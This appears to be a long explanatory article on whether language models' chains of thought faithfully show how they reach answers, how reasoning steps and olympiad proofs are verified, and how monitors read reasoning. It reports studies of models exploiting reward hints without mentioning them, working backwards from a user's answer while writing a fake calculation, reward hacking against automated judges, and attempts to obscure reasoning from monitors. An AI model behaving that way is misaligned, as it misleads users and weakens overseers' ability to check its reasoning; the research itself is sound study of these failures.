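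An unsolved problem is a stronger test. No training text can contain the answer, unless an old paper solved the problem and was overlooked. The model may still draw on published theorems and methods, but machine reasoning means using stored knowledge to reach a new conclusion. There is also no answer key, so mathematicians have to examine the argument to judge whether the model has succeeded, as with the Navier–Stokes result that OpenAI claimed in September 2026. An argument that reaches a true conclusion through an invalid step therefore no longer earns full marks.

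One solved problem shows only that a model can produce a good argument once. To judge how reliably it can do so, we also need to know how many problems the developers tried and how many failed arguments they discarded. A model could solve an open problem in mathematics and still miscount the letters in a word. Success on new problems is the best evidence that a model can go beyond what it has seen, but results on altered versions of easy problems are better evidence of how consistently it does so.

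## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

Many people look to a model's chain of thought to see how it reached an answer, since a correct answer alone does not show this. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), a position paper against this practice, estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought also present them as making a model interpretable. Among medical papers, the share was 16 of 42.

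A model's chain of thought comes before its answer but may not have led to it. The model might compute the answer while processing the question and then write a plausible justification. Researchers test for this in two main ways. They add something to the prompt that changes the answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it, or they change the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes.

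### The hint test

Sun and colleagues used a hint test on ReFIne. In this test, researchers suggest an answer in the prompt, for example by saying that a Stanford professor thinks it is C, and look only at the cases in which the model switches to that answer. The score is the percentage of those cases in which the written reasoning mentions the hint. If the hint changed 100 answers and the reasoning mentioned it in 25 of those cases, the model would score 25%.

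The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). In one experiment, the researchers reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct answer was always A. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations discussed the subject of the question and rarely mentioned the pattern. Across 13 tasks, biases like this one lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points.

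*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the test to reasoning models with six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a grading program that gave the answer away. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

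*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same kinds of hint on 12 reasoning models with published weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. Scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models were least likely to mention a hint that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%).

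A reasoning model writes a long private text and then a separate answer for the user, and it may mention a hint in one but not the other. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, studied 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint, searching both texts for keywords meant to detect mentions of the hint. The keywords appeared only in the private text in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed hints 819 times, and none of its answers contained a keyword. The search may overstate how often the private text mentions a hint, because the keywords include ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation".

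A hint test also works only if the model sometimes follows hints. According to *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a LessWrong post, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used clues in the prompt much less often than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all. Ignoring bad hints is an improvement, but it leaves researchers with fewer cases to score, and those cases may not be typical of the model.

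### What counts as a mention?

Suppose a model writes, "The professor thinks it is C, but let me work it out," and then gives an argument that concludes C. The text mentions the hint but does not present it as a reason for the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three ways of scoring such texts on the same 10,276 cases from the twelve-model study. The first method searched for 38 word patterns. The second ran the same search and sent the unmatched texts to a panel of three language models, which decided by majority vote. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

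| Model | Word search | Word search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The 39.7% to 89.9% range in *Lie to Me* therefore depends on using Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. With the panel as judge, the range is 37.1% to 98.9%, and Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh place to first.

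The methods disagreed most about the professor hint, where the panel method counted the text as faithful in 97.3% of the 2,034 cases and Sonnet in 53.9%. Only the panel method counted the text as faithful in 883 cases, and only Sonnet did in two. Models evidently mention the professor almost every time but often do not present the professor's opinion as a reason.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues but between 74.8% and 94.8% here. The judge cannot account for the whole difference, because the two studies also used different prompts and versions of the model. Even so, figures from different studies can't be compared as if they measured the same thing.

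### Hints that act without a mention

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test measures something narrower than faithfulness. Suppose a hint suggests that a metal is copper, and the model writes that the metal is copper because it is reddish and conducts electricity well. The hint may have led the model to look for evidence of copper, and that evidence may then have produced the answer. The text would then omit the hint but still show part of how the model reached the answer. Zaman and Srivastava call such an explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful.

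They began with an ordinary hint test on three small models, including Llama 3 8B. At least 80% of the chains that followed a hint did not mention it. They then measured how much of the hint's effect passed through the text. Let x be the question and c the chain that the model writes without a hint. Let x_h be the question with the hint and c_h the chain that the model writes after it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer and E is the average over questions, the two effects are:

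direct effect = E[p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)]

indirect effect = E[p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)]

The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when the hint is added to the prompt but the old chain is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the new chain is used without the hint in the prompt. Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 0.2. If adding the hint alone raises this to 0.5, the direct effect is 0.3. If using the new chain alone raises it to 0.4, the indirect effect is 0.2.

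With the professor hint, the indirect effect was greater than zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even in chains that did not mention the hint, so the hint affected the answer partly through the written reasoning. The indirect effect was also usually larger than the direct effect when black squares marked the correct options in the examples. The direct effect was usually larger when the metadata gave the answer away, which fits a model that adopts the answer and then justifies it. Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, differed with the metadata hint because its new chains made the hinted answer less likely.

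Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 chains for each question to see whether the model would eventually mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it was close to 90%. This is weaker evidence than the measured effects. If each chain had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶), but a user who read only one chain would usually find no mention. Also, only 36% of the mentions reported by their automatic judge were real, and it detected only 31% of the real ones.

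The indirect effects are still good evidence that a chain can influence an answer without mentioning the hint that shaped it. But an incomplete explanation can be as misleading as a false one. Suppose a manager had told the lender's staff to refuse Maria's loan, and they had then searched her file until they found a rule that justified the refusal. A letter that cited only the rule would leave out the manager's order, which she most needed to know about.

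### Changing the steps

The other main test changes the chain itself. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote 100 chains for each question, with an average of four sentences, and the researchers intervened in four ways:

- They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for an answer.
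- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced the whole chain with dots.
- They had a language model reword the beginning of the chain.

In one problem, 30% of the people in an invented country own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's written reasoning, it calculated 6%. That was not one of the options, so it chose 4.67%.

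The chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of a chain did not come merely from running the model for longer. Rewording the chain made little difference, which suggests that its exact wording did not carry hidden information that the model used. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their chains, perhaps because they could answer more of the questions without them.

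If the answer stays the same after these changes, that does not prove the text was unfaithful. Someone who can multiply 12 by 5 in their head will answer 60 even if you tear up their working, and the working may still describe what they did. An answer that depends on the text does not prove the text is faithful either, because the text may leave out a hint that also influenced the answer.

In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) ran a simple version of the test on newer models. The models answered 100 GSM8K problems with a chain of thought and then without one. If the two answers to a problem differed, Mehta counted the reasoning as faithful. The scores were 54% for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash. By this measure, a model that can do school arithmetic immediately gets a low score however accurate its working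 is. Claude's score rose to 89.1% when Mehta sampled five chains per problem instead of one. Sampling more chains should not change how the model writes each of them, so the measurement may be unstable.

### Decorative reasoning

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning chains of 16 models. They call a sentence necessary if removing it changes the answer, and sufficient if the model gives the same answer from that sentence alone. When GPT-5.4 classified film reviews as positive or negative, 0.1% of its sentences were necessary and 98.2% were sufficient. OpenAI's o4-mini was at the other extreme, with 74% to 88% of its sentences necessary on five of six tasks.

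Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning decorative if it neither improves accuracy nor contains many necessary sentences. They distinguish this from scaffolding, where writing out the reasoning helps although no particular sentence matters. Their clearest example of scaffolding is Kimi K2.5, whose accuracy on GSM8K was 2% when answering directly and 96% with written reasoning, though only about 1% of the sentences in that reasoning were necessary.

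A low score can also come from a good argument with several independent reasons. If a review calls a film slow, badly acted and far too long, you can drop any one of these complaints and still conclude that the reviewer disliked it. Basu and Chakraborty's follow-up supports this explanation. When they wrote reviews with conflicting evidence, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, the share of necessary sentences rose to between 28% and 35% for three models whose reasoning had looked decorative. A chain can also state a result more than once, so the model can still find it after the researchers delete one sentence.

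Steps near the end of a chain may matter less than earlier ones. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), Basu and Chakraborty corrupted steps at different positions and tracked the model's internal states. They report that the steps' influence peaked 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, at a point they call the reasoning horizon, and that later steps had almost no influence.

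Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, look beyond the final answer and compare the steps with one another. For each step, they identify which earlier steps it logically needs, then measure how much the model's wording of it depends on those steps and how much on others. If D₂ is the dependence on the steps it needs and D₁ the dependence on the rest, the unfaithful share is:

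D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

Suppose step 4 follows from step 1 alone. If the model gets 7 units of information for step 4 from step 1 and 3 units from steps 2 and 3 combined, the share that comes from outside step 1 is 0.3. The reader sees an argument from step 1, but the model also used steps 2 and 3.

Liu and colleagues found that models tended to be less certain of their answers when this share was high at the answer itself. The share was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct, so a faithfulness score is not a good way to find wrong answers.

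### Working backwards from an answer

Tests on text alone don't show what the model computes as it writes. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used an attribution graph to examine Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation in one case. They asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5 and round down, and told it that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku cannot calculate that cosine without tools, but it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that five times 0.8 was 4.

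The graph showed that Haiku worked backward from the user's answer, although its written reasoning reads like a calculation that happens to confirm that answer. Haiku took the 4 from the prompt, divided it by the 5 it was about to multiply by, and wrote the result as the value of the cosine. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.76, so the correct answer is 3.

When the problem instead contained the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can calculate, the graph showed the model working out the root as its text claimed. The two written chains look equally sensible. The graph for the cosine problem establishes that models can work backwards, though not how often they do. It also rules out the more innocent explanation that the model calculated the cosine and just left the hint out of its text.

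### Answers settled before the text ends

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied many more cases with probes. A probe is a small program trained to predict something from the vectors inside a model, in this case which of four options the model will finally choose. The team applied probes at every point in the chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. For comparison, they interrupted each chain and made the model answer immediately, and asked another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the text so far indicated a final answer.

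On MMLU, where many questions mainly require recall, the probes could often predict the final answer from the start, long before Gemini could find it in the text. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B more than 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, and the probe's prediction did not change. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

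On the harder science questions in GPQA-Diamond, by contrast, the probes began near chance and improved as the chain went on, at about the same rate as Gemini reading the text. For R1, the difference between the slopes of the two accuracy curves was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so a sizeable gap remained even on the hard questions.

Some of the apparent hesitation in a chain seems to be real. R1 wrote things like "wait" or changed direction about 0.045 times per step in ordinary MMLU chains, but 0.020 times per step in chains where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. In a question about printing part of a list in Python 3, R1 first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. When R1 wrote that the two versions differ, the probe's prediction changed too. But across many chains, the researchers found that neither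 the text nor the probe's prediction consistently changed first.

A probe shows that information about the answer is present, but the model may still be using its text. A person who is fairly sure of an answer may also go through the alternatives to check it, and that checking is not just for show. However, when the researchers ended R1's chains as soon as the probe was 95% confident, R1 kept 97% of its MMLU performance and used 68% fewer tokens. Most of the later text on those questions was therefore unnecessary for the answer, though it may have had other uses.

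### Invalid traces that help

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly and colleagues, whose work Højer cites, tested whether a chain of thought that helps a model reach correct answers is also a good argument. They trained transformers to write out the steps of a standard search algorithm before giving a path through a maze. A program could check every step, so the researchers did not have to rely on human readers or another language model.

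Models trained only on correct traces still wrote invalid ones, even when they then gave a correct path. The researchers also trained models on traces from other mazes, so the steps had nothing to do with the problem. These models found paths about as well as those trained on correct traces, and in some cases better, including on kinds of maze they had not seen in training.

The irrelevant traces must have helped in some way other than by supporting the conclusion, but researchers have not established how. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from dots, but their model had not been trained with dots, whereas Stechly's models had learned to produce the irrelevant traces. Stechly's experiments used small models and one narrow type of problem, so they do not show that the chains of commercial models are irrelevant. The result does mean that a correct answer is no evidence that the trace before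 it is valid. Anyone using a chain of thought as an argument has to check its steps, and even if the steps are valid, they may not be how the model reached its answer.

### How training changes the text

Rewarding a model for correct final answers also rewards writing text that helps it reach them, but does not directly reward an accurate account of how it did so. Chen and colleagues found that more training of this kind at first made a Claude model mention hints more often, but the rate then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

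They also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint almost every time, but in most of these settings fewer than 2% of their chains of thought mentioned it.

Findings from other studies differ on the overall effect of reinforcement learning. Han and colleagues, cited by Basu and Chakraborty, found that the standard method lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. Basu and Chakraborty found the highest shares of necessary sentences in models trained by reinforcement learning, such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and concluded that this training produces genuine reasoning. Their comparison is partly circular because they relied on Grok-4's behavior in their tests to classify its reasoning mode as trained without reinforcement learning. xAI has not disclosed how it trained that mode.

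The findings may also conflict because the studies measure different things. Training can make a model depend more on its written reasoning, which a removal test would detect, without making it more likely to mention a hint. Developers could instead reward faithfulness directly. Liu and colleagues trained models to rely more on the steps that logically support each conclusion, and report that this improved the properties they targeted without lowering accuracy.

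### Unfaithful but informative

A person can monitor a model for cheating if its written reasoning contains enough to reveal the cheating, even if the account is incomplete. This property of the text is called monitorability, and a chain of thought can have it without being faithful in every detail.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR in August 2025, argues that using a hint such as a professor's opinion is too easy to require written reasoning, because a model can do it in a single forward pass. Planning sabotage, however, would probably take many steps, and the model would have to write at least some of them down.

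METR tested this by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics problems they could not solve without help, along with clues to the answers. If a model got a problem right, it must have used the clue. Some of the 131 clues were simple, while others required work. One gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

The results depended on how METR defined faithfulness. A strict definition required the text to acknowledge the clue, and models often failed to do so even when the clue was complex. A relaxed definition also accepted text that showed every major step in working the clue out. A model that claimed to have seen "7 + 8 × 2" in a dream and then calculated 23 would meet the relaxed definition but not the strict one. Out of 21,272 attempts with clues that the models could not use without a chain of thought, METR found only three that plausibly failed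 to meet the relaxed definition.

METR also gave the chains to a detector, OpenAI's o3 model, without telling it whether there had been a clue. The detector correctly identified 99.3% of the attempts that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. It caught about 99% even when the clues were so simple that the tested model needed no chain to use them.

These rates are impressive, but most alarms will be false if cheating is rare. If a model cheats in 1% of tasks, only about one alarm in five would be genuine. That may be acceptable if people can investigate every alarm. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which could have made them discuss the clues more openly. It tried to counter this by prompting models to obscure their reasoning, and reports that the results held up against modest attempts to do so.

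METR's argument is convincing for behaviour that needs a long written plan, but less reassuring about a simple bias, such as favouring the user's opinion, which a model can apply without writing anything.

*Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* adds a measure of how much a chain includes, because an accurate chain can still omit something important. Scores differed greatly between models. For the professor hint, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7%, while Qwen 2.5 72B, which lacks the same training in long reasoning, scored 43.9%. In September 2026, OpenAI stated in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* that monitorability had fallen.

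### Reasoning in vectors

All of this monitoring relies on the model having to write its intermediate results in words. Hao and colleagues at Meta removed that requirement in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). Their method, Coconut, feeds the model's final vector back in as the next input at each step, instead of a token. The researchers first trained the model on written chains, then gradually replaced the written steps with vectors.

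Because a vector carries more information than a token, it can represent several possible next steps at once. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, Coconut solved 97.0% of a set of logic puzzles that require search, compared with 77.5% for written chains. On GSM8K, it solved 34.1%, compared with 42.9% for written chains. A later method, CODI, matched written chains on GSM8K with a model of the same size. Geiping and colleagues (2025) instead trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model that can run the same block of layers many times before it writes each token.

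When reasoning contains no words, researchers cannot check whether it mentions a hint or delete a sentence from it. They have to interpret its vectors instead, as they do with probes. Hao and colleagues tried this on a problem about someone who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. When they converted the model's first vector into words, the most likely ones included "180" and "9". Each is a correct first step towards the total of 540 metres, since 3 × 60 = 180 and 3 × 3 = 9, but the list does not show which one the model then used.

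## How can the steps of a model's reasoning be checked?

If each step of a chain of thought is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 50-step chain is free of errors about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), and a 200-step chain about 13% of the time. Spot checks help little, because someone who reads five steps of a 50-step chain with one mistake has only a 10% chance of finding it.

A model can improve these odds by rereading its work. If it corrects four in five of its mistakes, the error rate falls to 0.2% per step, and about 90% of 50-step chains end without an error. But a model can also change a correct step to a wrong one. If it does this to one correct step in 200, the share of chains without an error drops to about 70%.

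Errors are not really independent either. A model that misreads the question may get every later step wrong, while another chain of reasoning on the same subject has no mistakes. Self-correction probably works worst here, because the model rereads its steps with the same misunderstanding.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated correction on 30 problems of the kind set at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra wrote 128 proofs for each problem, judged them itself, and rewrote the best ones using its own criticisms. It had accepted a proof for five problems after the first round and for 23 after the eighth. A jury of three models from other companies gave those 23 proofs 145 of a possible 161 points, so most of the improvement seems real, but Nemotron had accepted some flawed proofs.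 Because the procedure combines correction with many attempts, the results do not show how well a model finds an error in a single chain of reasoning.

### Labels for individual steps

A developer who rewards only correct final answers will also reward faulty steps that happen to produce them, such as simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. Process supervision avoids this by labelling each step. The best-known early collection of labels is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2023. People marked each step of a model's solutions to competition mathematics problems as correct, incorrect or neutral, which produced about 800,000 labels.

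Developers use such labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. If it gives the four steps of a solution 0.99, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.95, a developer can score the whole solution by multiplying these numbers, which gives about 0.55, or by taking the lowest, 0.60. The product tends to be lower for long solutions even when no step looks suspicious, and the minimum doesn't reflect how many steps are doubtful. The developer can use the scores to pick the best of several solutions or as rewards in training. An outcome reward model gives a single score to the whole text. Wang and colleagues report that Lightman's team found process reward models more reliable.

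Labeling steps as right or wrong is expensive, especially when only an expert can tell. ThinkPRM, a verifier that writes out its reasons for accepting or rejecting each step, needs far fewer labels, according to *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026). *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a way to train a reward model from a language model's judgments about where the first error occurs. A reward model trained this way could miss the same errors as the language model.

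ProcessBench tests whether verifiers can find the first wrong step in solutions to problems that range from school arithmetic to olympiad level. Several process reward models did worse on the harder problems, where people most need help. *Hard2Verify* (2025) focuses on these harder problems, using answers that leading models wrote to recent olympiad questions. It also applies a stricter rule, counting a step as wrong if it rests on an earlier mistake, even if it follows logically from that mistake.

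*MedPRMBench* (2026) applies the idea to medicine, using 6,500 chains of reasoning with errors deliberately inserted. A reward model built for this benchmark found 69% of the wrong steps in chains that a language model had originally written and 81% in the others. Two of the general-purpose models tested, QwQ-32B and a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, flagged unusually many steps as wrong. A verifier can find every error by flagging every step, so its rate of false alarms matters as much as the share of errors it finds.

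A verifier that is good at recognising correct final answers may still be bad at finding wrong steps. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the two abilities separately.

### ARES

A verifier that reads the whole chain at once may accept a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake, because the chain includes the mistaken claim that supports it. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes ARES, a method meant to prevent this by judging each step only on claims that have already passed.

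The method divides a text into base claims, which are the facts and rules supplied with the question, and derived claims, which the model adds. It also needs an entailment model, ℰ, which takes premises and a conclusion and returns the probability that the premises support the conclusion. For instance, if Sarah put on her running shoes and stretched by the sidewalk at sunset, an entailment model might assign a probability of 0.85 to the conclusion that she is going for an evening run. The experiments used a language model as the entailment model.

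Suppose there are n base claims and m derived claims. The chain is "hard-sound" if, for every k from 1 to m:

ℰ((C₁, …, Cₙ₊ₖ₋₁), Cₙ₊ₖ) = 1

In words, the claims before each derived claim must support it with certainty. Few chains in ordinary language meet this standard, so ARES calculates a score between 0 and 1 for each derived claim:

1. It starts with the base claims as premises.
2. It asks the entailment model how strongly the current premises support the next derived claim.
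3. It adds that claim to the premises with a probability equal to the answer. A claim that gets 0.2 becomes a premise in about one run out of five.
4. It continues to the end of the chain, repeats the whole process many times, and averages the answers for each claim.

Suppose the first derived claim gets a score of 0.2. The second follows with certainty if the first is among the premises, but has a probability of 0.1 without it. The second claim's score is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, so doubt about the first claim lowers the second claim's score.

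In one of the paper's examples, the base claims are a fact and a list of rules such as VD → H3, which means H3 follows from VD. The model has already derived VD correctly. Its next four claims use the rules VD → H3, H3 → AZ, AZ → SG and SG → C6, but the list doesn't contain AZ → SG.

| Claim | Correct? | ARES | Entailment from all earlier claims | Language model judging the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
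| H3, from VD | Yes | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AZ, from H3 | Yes | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SG, from AZ | No | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C6, from SG | No | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three methods catch the invented rule. Only ARES rejects the last claim, because it has already dropped SG from the premises.

With GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model, ARES averaged a macro-F1 of 72.1% on four benchmarks, 8.2 points ahead of the competing methods. A verifier scores well on macro-F1 by recognising both correct and incorrect steps without too many false alarms. On synthetic chains of up to 50 steps like the one above, ARES stayed at 89% or higher, while the other methods fell to between 30% and 40%.

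ARES's advantage is much smaller on more natural material. On PRMBench, a set of mathematical solutions with modified steps, asking the model to judge the whole chain worked as well as ARES with GPT-4o-mini (64.3% against 64.0%) and better with the small model Qwen3-4B (67.5% against 63.6%). Errors that spread from step to step are less common in such data, and labelers do not always mark them. ARES scored best in five of the eight combinations of benchmark and model.

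The "guarantees" in the paper's title are also limited to sampling error. For a chain with ten derived claims, 265 runs are enough to give a 90% chance that every score is within 0.1 of the value that unlimited runs would produce. If the entailment model wrongly accepts an inference, more runs will not correct the mistake.

ARES assumes that the base claims are true, so they must be checked separately. The property that You and colleagues call soundness is closer to what logicians call validity, because a chain with a false base claim could get a perfect score. ARES can still detect a step that misquotes a base claim, for example by copying 2/5 as 3/5.

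### Grading olympiad proofs

Many proof problems have no final answer to compare with a key, so someone has to read the argument. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, each of the six problems is worth seven points, with partial credit for real progress.

In spring 2025, Petrov and colleagues gave leading models the problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which uses the same scale, and had human experts grade the proofs. In the updated results of their paper, *Proof or Bluff?*, Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 25% of the points and every other model got less than 5%. Some of these models already did well in competitions that require only a numerical answer.

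In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced 35 points at the IMO, with complete solutions to five problems. Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025) reported that no AI system had reached the gold-medal threshold before. Different people graded the two results. The head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, wrote in a post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison that IMO coordinators had graded and certified his company's result. The Express Tribune also reported that IMO judges had certified the companies that cooperated with them. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI did not enter and used three former medallists as graders. Even for official entries, the organisers could vouch only for the proofs. According to AFP (2025), the IMO's president said they could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped.

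A year later, several developers claimed perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved.

| Year | System | Claimed score | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Google's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Three former medallists, for OpenAI |
| 2026 | Nvidia's Nemotron system | 30 | Official IMO graders |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organisers, according to the company |
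| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | IMO organisers, according to press reports |
| 2026 | Four models tested by an investor | 42 each | AI agents based on Claude |

The evidence for the two Chinese companies' scores comes mainly from their own announcements. *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (The Straits Times, 2026) included a statement from Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote, that it had submitted its solutions to the IMO for grading and that no person had intervened. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) credited the company with the first perfect score by an AI model.

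The investor, Deedy Das, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI himself. *Premieră mondială* (2026), in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, reports that Claude-based agents did the grading, so Anthropic's technology graded Anthropic's own entry. The scores may still be right, but they are much weaker evidence than official marks.

Grading rules also matter. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes an unofficial test of five models on the 2026 IMO problems. A proof received seven points if it was complete and none if it left an essential step unproved. A different model audited each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems under this rule. The less capable models did not solve Problem 3 in any of 18 runs, though some of those attempts might have earned a point or two under IMO rules.

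### Language models as judges

Expert graders are scarce, so developers increasingly use language models to mark proofs. Nwadike and colleagues recommend mechanical checks wherever possible, such as redoing the arithmetic or replaying an agent's actions. They treat a judge with a list of marking criteria as a fallback that provides weaker evidence.

To measure how much weaker, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the 2025 USA olympiad and planted errors in them. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions. The researchers compared grades using a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

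κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49

Here Oᵢⱼ is how often one grader gives i points and the other gives j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often that would happen by chance. The statistic is 1 when the graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. The weight w makes a three-point disagreement count nine times as much as a one-point disagreement.

The two experts reached 0.76. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and differed by at most one point 85% of the time, so even human grades are uncertain by a point or so. None of the 14 models in the main comparison reached 0.70, even with a correct solution and a detailed marking scheme. With only the problem and the proof, the best score was 0.53. A judge would have to work this way on a new theorem, because nobody has written a marking scheme for one.

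Agreement improved when the researchers had a model argue for each possible grade from 0 to 7 and then rate how fair the arguments were. The more promising grades received further ratings. This method raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.46 to 0.63, but it still needs a correct solution and a marking scheme.

Simpler statistics, such as the rate of agreement with human verdicts, can make an automated judge look better than it is. In the data used by *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), humans passed only about 30% of the proofs, so a judge that failed every proof would agree with them 71.5% of the time.

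Three of the four models also tended to grade too generously. When each model graded the 48 solutions once, Kimi K2.5 gave on average 2.2 points too many out of seven, Qwen3.5-27B 1.7 and Gemini 3 Pro 1.4, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.7 too few. The solutions were mostly well written, because the researchers had started from correct ones. The overgrading could reflect a bias toward fluent proofs, or the models may have missed the planted errors. To find out which, an experimenter could give the models polished and clumsy versions of the same flawed argument.

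Proofs are harder to judge when they can be revised in response to the judge's comments. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports that an automatic grader for a set of olympiad-style problems agreed closely with human graders overall (a correlation of 0.93) but could be less accurate on proofs written by AI. The paper suggests that a gap between the automatic and human grades may be a sign of reward hacking, in which a system finds ways to score well without doing the task. This can happen without any intention to deceive. If a system keeps rewriting a proof until the judge reports no errors, any errors that remain are ones the judge missed.

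Nvidia built its olympiad system to limit this problem. Two versions of Nemotron each judged a proof eight times, and the system accepted it only if all 16 verdicts were favourable. Moshkov and colleagues tested this rule on 300 proofs, using the jury of outside models as the standard. It accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. When 14 favourable verdicts were enough, it accepted 17.0% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 59.4% of the correct ones. The researchers chose the strict rule because accepting a bad proof ends the search for a better one, while a rejected good proof stays in the pool and can still be submitted.

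More verdicts help only if the judges make different mistakes. One of the two versions accepted eight incorrect proofs when used alone, and adding the other removed six of them. A third version removed only two. One proof received full marks in all 24 verdicts from the three versions, although it relied on an invalid symmetry argument and a counterexample disproved its conclusion. If each verdict had an independent 50% chance of missing the error, the chance of 24 misses would be about one in 17 million.

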